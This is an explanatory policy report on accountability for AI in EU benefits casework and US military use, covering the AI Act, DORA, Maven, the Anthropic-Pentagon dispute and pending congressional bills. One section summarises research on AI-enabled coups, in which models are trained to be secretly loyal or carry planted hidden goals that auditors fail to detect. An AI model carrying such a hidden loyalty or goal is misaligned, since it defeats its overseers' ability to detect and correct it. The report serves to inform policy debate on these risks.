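Suppose a welfare ministry in an EU country buys casework software from an integrator. The software uses a developer's model, hosted by a cloud company, to read medical letters and recommend whether to continue disability payments. The cloud company sets a retirement date for that version of the model, so the integrator switches to a newer one, which is worse at reading handwriting. The new version reads a doctor's "cannot walk unaided" as "can walk unaided" and recommends stopping a man's payments. The official in charge, who has to check 100 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every four and a half minutes, approves it. The man wins his appeal five months later.

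| Party | What it knew | What it could have prevented | Main duties under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its tests had shown the weakness, but it had never heard of the ministry's software | The release of the new version | Document the model for companies that build on it |
| Host | The retirement date | The retirement of the old version on its platform | No separate role; must agree on information and access if it supplies part of a high-risk system |
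| Integrator | The purpose of the software and the date of the switch; it had tested only typed letters | The switch | Manage risks, test, document, monitor, correct faults and report serious incidents |
| Client | Appeals were rising, but it didn't know why | The decision, and any further use of the software | Supervise the system, keep logs, and suspend use if it appears to put people's rights at risk |

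The integrator was in the best position to prevent the error. If the new version misread one handwritten letter in twenty, a test on 100 such letters would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. The ministry could have insisted on that test only if it had known about the switch.

### What European law gives the client

The AI Act treats software that public bodies use to assess people's entitlement to essential benefits as high-risk. The integrator developed the system and sells it under its own name, so it is the *provider* and has the heaviest duties. The ministry is the *deployer*. It must assign people with the competence and authority to oversee the system, though the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each case. It must also explain the system's role in the decision if the man asks.

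A client can become a provider without intending to. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* explains that this may happen if the client puts its own name on a system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose. A ministry that retrains its casework software could therefore take over the integrator's duties along with the right to modify the software. It remains unclear how large a change has to be to shift these duties, or how providers, deployers, integrators and subcontractors should divide responsibility. Suppliers may also withhold evidence the client needs, citing trade secrets, security or the limits of the contract.

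The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Benefits software falls under the earlier date. Until then, the ministry has to obtain test results and notice of changes through its contract.

The man would probably have to seek compensation from the ministry under national law. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as missed payments.

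Banks and insurers have stronger rights over their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, leaves a bank fully responsible for its legal obligations when it buys technology, but it also requires certain terms in the bank's contracts. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the bank and its regulator must be able to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank also needs an exit plan, and the supplier must keep the service running during a transition period. When the contract ends, the bank must be able to get its data back in an accessible format.

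EU financial authorities can also directly supervise suppliers that many firms depend on. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank that buys loan software from an integrator may therefore find it easier to inspect the cloud host than the model's developer, unless the integrator has negotiated inspection rights with the developer too. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which 75% of responding financial firms already used AI, and about a third of the uses were implemented by another company.

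DORA's exit rights give a bank time and data, but not the model. A ministry could still copy these terms into its own contracts. Inspection rights might have revealed the untested switch. A transition period would have let the ministry keep the old version a little longer, but only if the host had promised the integrator the same.

### Responsibility for military decisions

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Existing law still holds commanders and states responsible for attacks, whether or not they use AI. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that AI makes this responsibility harder to establish. Flawed data, a wrong output, a hurried operator and weak supervision may all contribute to the same civilian death.

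Palantir's Maven software has used models from more than one developer. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. The military used the software to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one every three minutes. Many officers work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target. An investigator would need to know how long the check took for each strike, which model produced each output, and what the officer saw. In early tests, Maven recognised tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate was only 30%. A commander who relied on it in winter without knowing this would be legally responsible for a mistake that the testers could have predicted.

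The use of AI in an operation doesn't prove that AI caused the harm, so good records are as important for clearing a supplier as for blaming one. After a strike on an elementary school in Minab during the same campaign, news reports indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse a lawful use?

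After Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute gave one of the clearest arguments against private limits. In a statement, he accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline to sell to it, but argued that the company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss a developer's chief executive. The argument is strongest once an armed force depends on a model, because the force may not be able to replace the supplier in time.

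One reply is that Anthropic had stated both of its limits before the Pentagon signed the agreement, so it did not surprise an already dependent client with a veto. It also had no way to block a use of Claude Gov. A more general reply is that elected officials are accountable only for what voters, courts or legislators can find out about, and surveillance is particularly easy to hide.

ACLU and CDT describe how much surveillance the law already permits. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from Americans' phones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked devices inside it and follow one elsewhere. Military customers also bought data that a broker had collected through ordinary apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app.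 The time people needed to analyse such data used to give some protection, but ACLU and CDT point out that AI can process in moments what once took dozens of analysts weeks or months.

But a company's refusal protects people only as long as the company maintains it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the 2025 negotiations, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it from giving up the last two. A supplier can also refuse a use that most people would support. When Musk declined to extend Starlink to Sevastopol, Ukrainians had no more say in his decision than Americans have in Anthropic's usage policy.

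A supplier has a stronger case for refusing surveillance uses than weapons uses. Wrongly refusing a surveillance request usually causes delay, but if a request is wrongly approved, the people watched may never find out and so can't complain. Wrongly refusing a weapons request during an attack can lead to deaths within minutes. Armed forces also have commanders, rules of engagement and testing procedures for weapons, although these work only if officers have time to follow them. In both cases, a legislature could decide which uses to forbid, and it would be more accountable than either the company or the officials who want to use the system.

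### Contracts as a substitute for law

Tillipman calls the present American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Legislators debate a statute in public and it binds everyone it covers, while a contract binds only its signatories, who may keep its text secret. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms in March after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The public had some influence, but through pressure on a company. Altman announced the change on social media, and no legislative committee had examined it.

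The usual remedies also come too late. If the Pentagon interprets "lawful" more broadly than its supplier does, it can act on its own interpretation while the supplier complains. The Contract Disputes Act gives suppliers a procedure for disputes under ordinary federal contracts, but it doesn't cover other transaction agreements, so a supplier under one of those has only the procedure it negotiated. The supplier could terminate the agreement, but the use it objected to would already have happened. It also might not be able to withdraw its system. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

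Contracts do have the advantage of speed. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, ordered the Pentagon in its fiscal year 2026 version to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. By then the Pentagon may have replaced the models it uses today several times. By contrast, OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their contract terms within days. It therefore makes sense to settle technical details such as filters and test scores by contract, but a ban on a particular use shouldn't need rewriting with every new model.

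Competition makes a contractual limit weaker still when only one supplier insists on it. By 1 May 2026, about nine weeks after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Suppose each of eight suppliers would refuse a certain request with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is

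0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43,

so an official who can try every model has a better than even chance of getting an answer, even though each supplier is strict. Real suppliers influence one another, and their refusals are not independent. If they all followed the same industry norm, the chance would be much closer to that of a single refusal. A statute would have a similar effect without relying on their agreement.

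A supplier that refuses a government's request can gain customers among the public. Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, and Tillipman notes that the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. This may encourage developers with millions of ordinary customers to keep some limits. An integrator that sells only to governments would have no such customers to gain, and no company can attract them by refusing a classified request that the public never hears about.

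### Could AI let a few people seize power?

People who try to seize a state have usually needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run ministries, and technicians to keep the power and telephones working. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those who might refuse.

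They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and armed forces might then build that model into their weapons and command systems. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons research that nobody else could match.

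These arguments concern systems more capable than today's, so no experiment can test them directly. A state would also need enough robots, or enough willing people, to carry out its software's decisions. But the concern about secret loyalties already has some support, because in the study by Marks and colleagues, the team that could only send prompts failed to find the model's planted goal.

Owning such systems and buying them carry different risks. If a state owns the developer, its leaders can direct both how the model is trained and how the armed forces use it. A president who wanted a model that never refused an order could tell the laboratory to make one. A legislature might stop this if it had its own experts and access to the laboratory, but secrecy would make both difficult. If the state buys from a company instead, executives whom no voter chose control the training. They have no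 army, but they could gain influence over one if it came to depend on their models.

When control is divided, a plot needs more people. If a company trains the model, the armed forces decide where to use it, and outside evaluators can inspect the training, any of the three may notice the plot or refuse to take part. This probably lowers the risk, but only while the parties really are separate. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the company gives up its right to object to particular uses, so the protection depends largely on what it trained the model to refuse. Shared ownership can also weaken the separation. The Pentagon has been taking ownership stakes in private companies. A Senate panel wants guardrails on such investments, an oversight board, and briefings for Congress, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

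Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers is good protection against one secretly loyal model, because the others would not share its loyalty. But it also makes it easier for someone to find a model that will carry out an illegal order. A government that follows this advice should therefore require every supplier's model to refuse such orders, and have outsiders test whether it does. With more parties involved, ordinary mistakes like the one in the welfare ministry will also be harder to trace unless each party has to keep its own records.

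### The proposals before Congress

By June 2026, senators had introduced several bills on military AI. The table combines Just Security's comparison with details from Gizmodo, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* and the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) by Senator Slotkin's office.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban three uses, including launching nuclear weapons; require AI used for force to make no more errors than trained operators |
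| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Give a human commander the final say; require targeting records; protect whistleblowers |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Require training and design that help commanders understand and supervise a system |
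| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Require testing and certification, and sort systems by how much human judgement they need |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and judgement of its staff |

None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control. Just Security asks how much time and information operators need for their approval to be a real safeguard, and whether approving only a final output is enough. The official in the welfare ministry had the same problem.

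The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons-Reed bill, and parts of Kelly's, in its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require that people can supervise and stop military AI systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* thinks the rules would also cover software that plans strikes, which would matter for Maven. But the draft assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposes to cut by two-thirds.

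The draft would settle only part of the Anthropic dispute. It largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it wouldn't enact Anthropic's limit on them. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other senators' bills. But the draft would write the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Pentagon can now change that standard by itself, although Basumallik and colleagues note that it must brief Congress within 30 days of doing so. It must also report within 30 days of waiving its rules for a particular autonomous weapon.

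A statute would affect existing contracts too. If Congress made a purpose unlawful, an agreement that allows "all lawful purposes" would no longer allow it, so one law could limit all the Pentagon's suppliers without anyone renegotiating.

The House has been less inclined to add limits. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the House draft would speed up the deployment of AI models but did not strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. An amendment by Representative George Whitesides, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, would require the Pentagon to notify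 domestic suppliers that hold a security clearance, and give them a chance to respond, when it acts on a supply chain risk.

None of these limits on use was law at the start of December 2026. Huber (2026) notes in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that negotiators were still working on the final NDAA on 28 November. They could keep, weaken or drop the Senate committee's rules.

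If they drop them, the next Congress may try again. Democrats, who sponsored most of the bills, won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But new limits on the Pentagon would need either the President's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member takes part.
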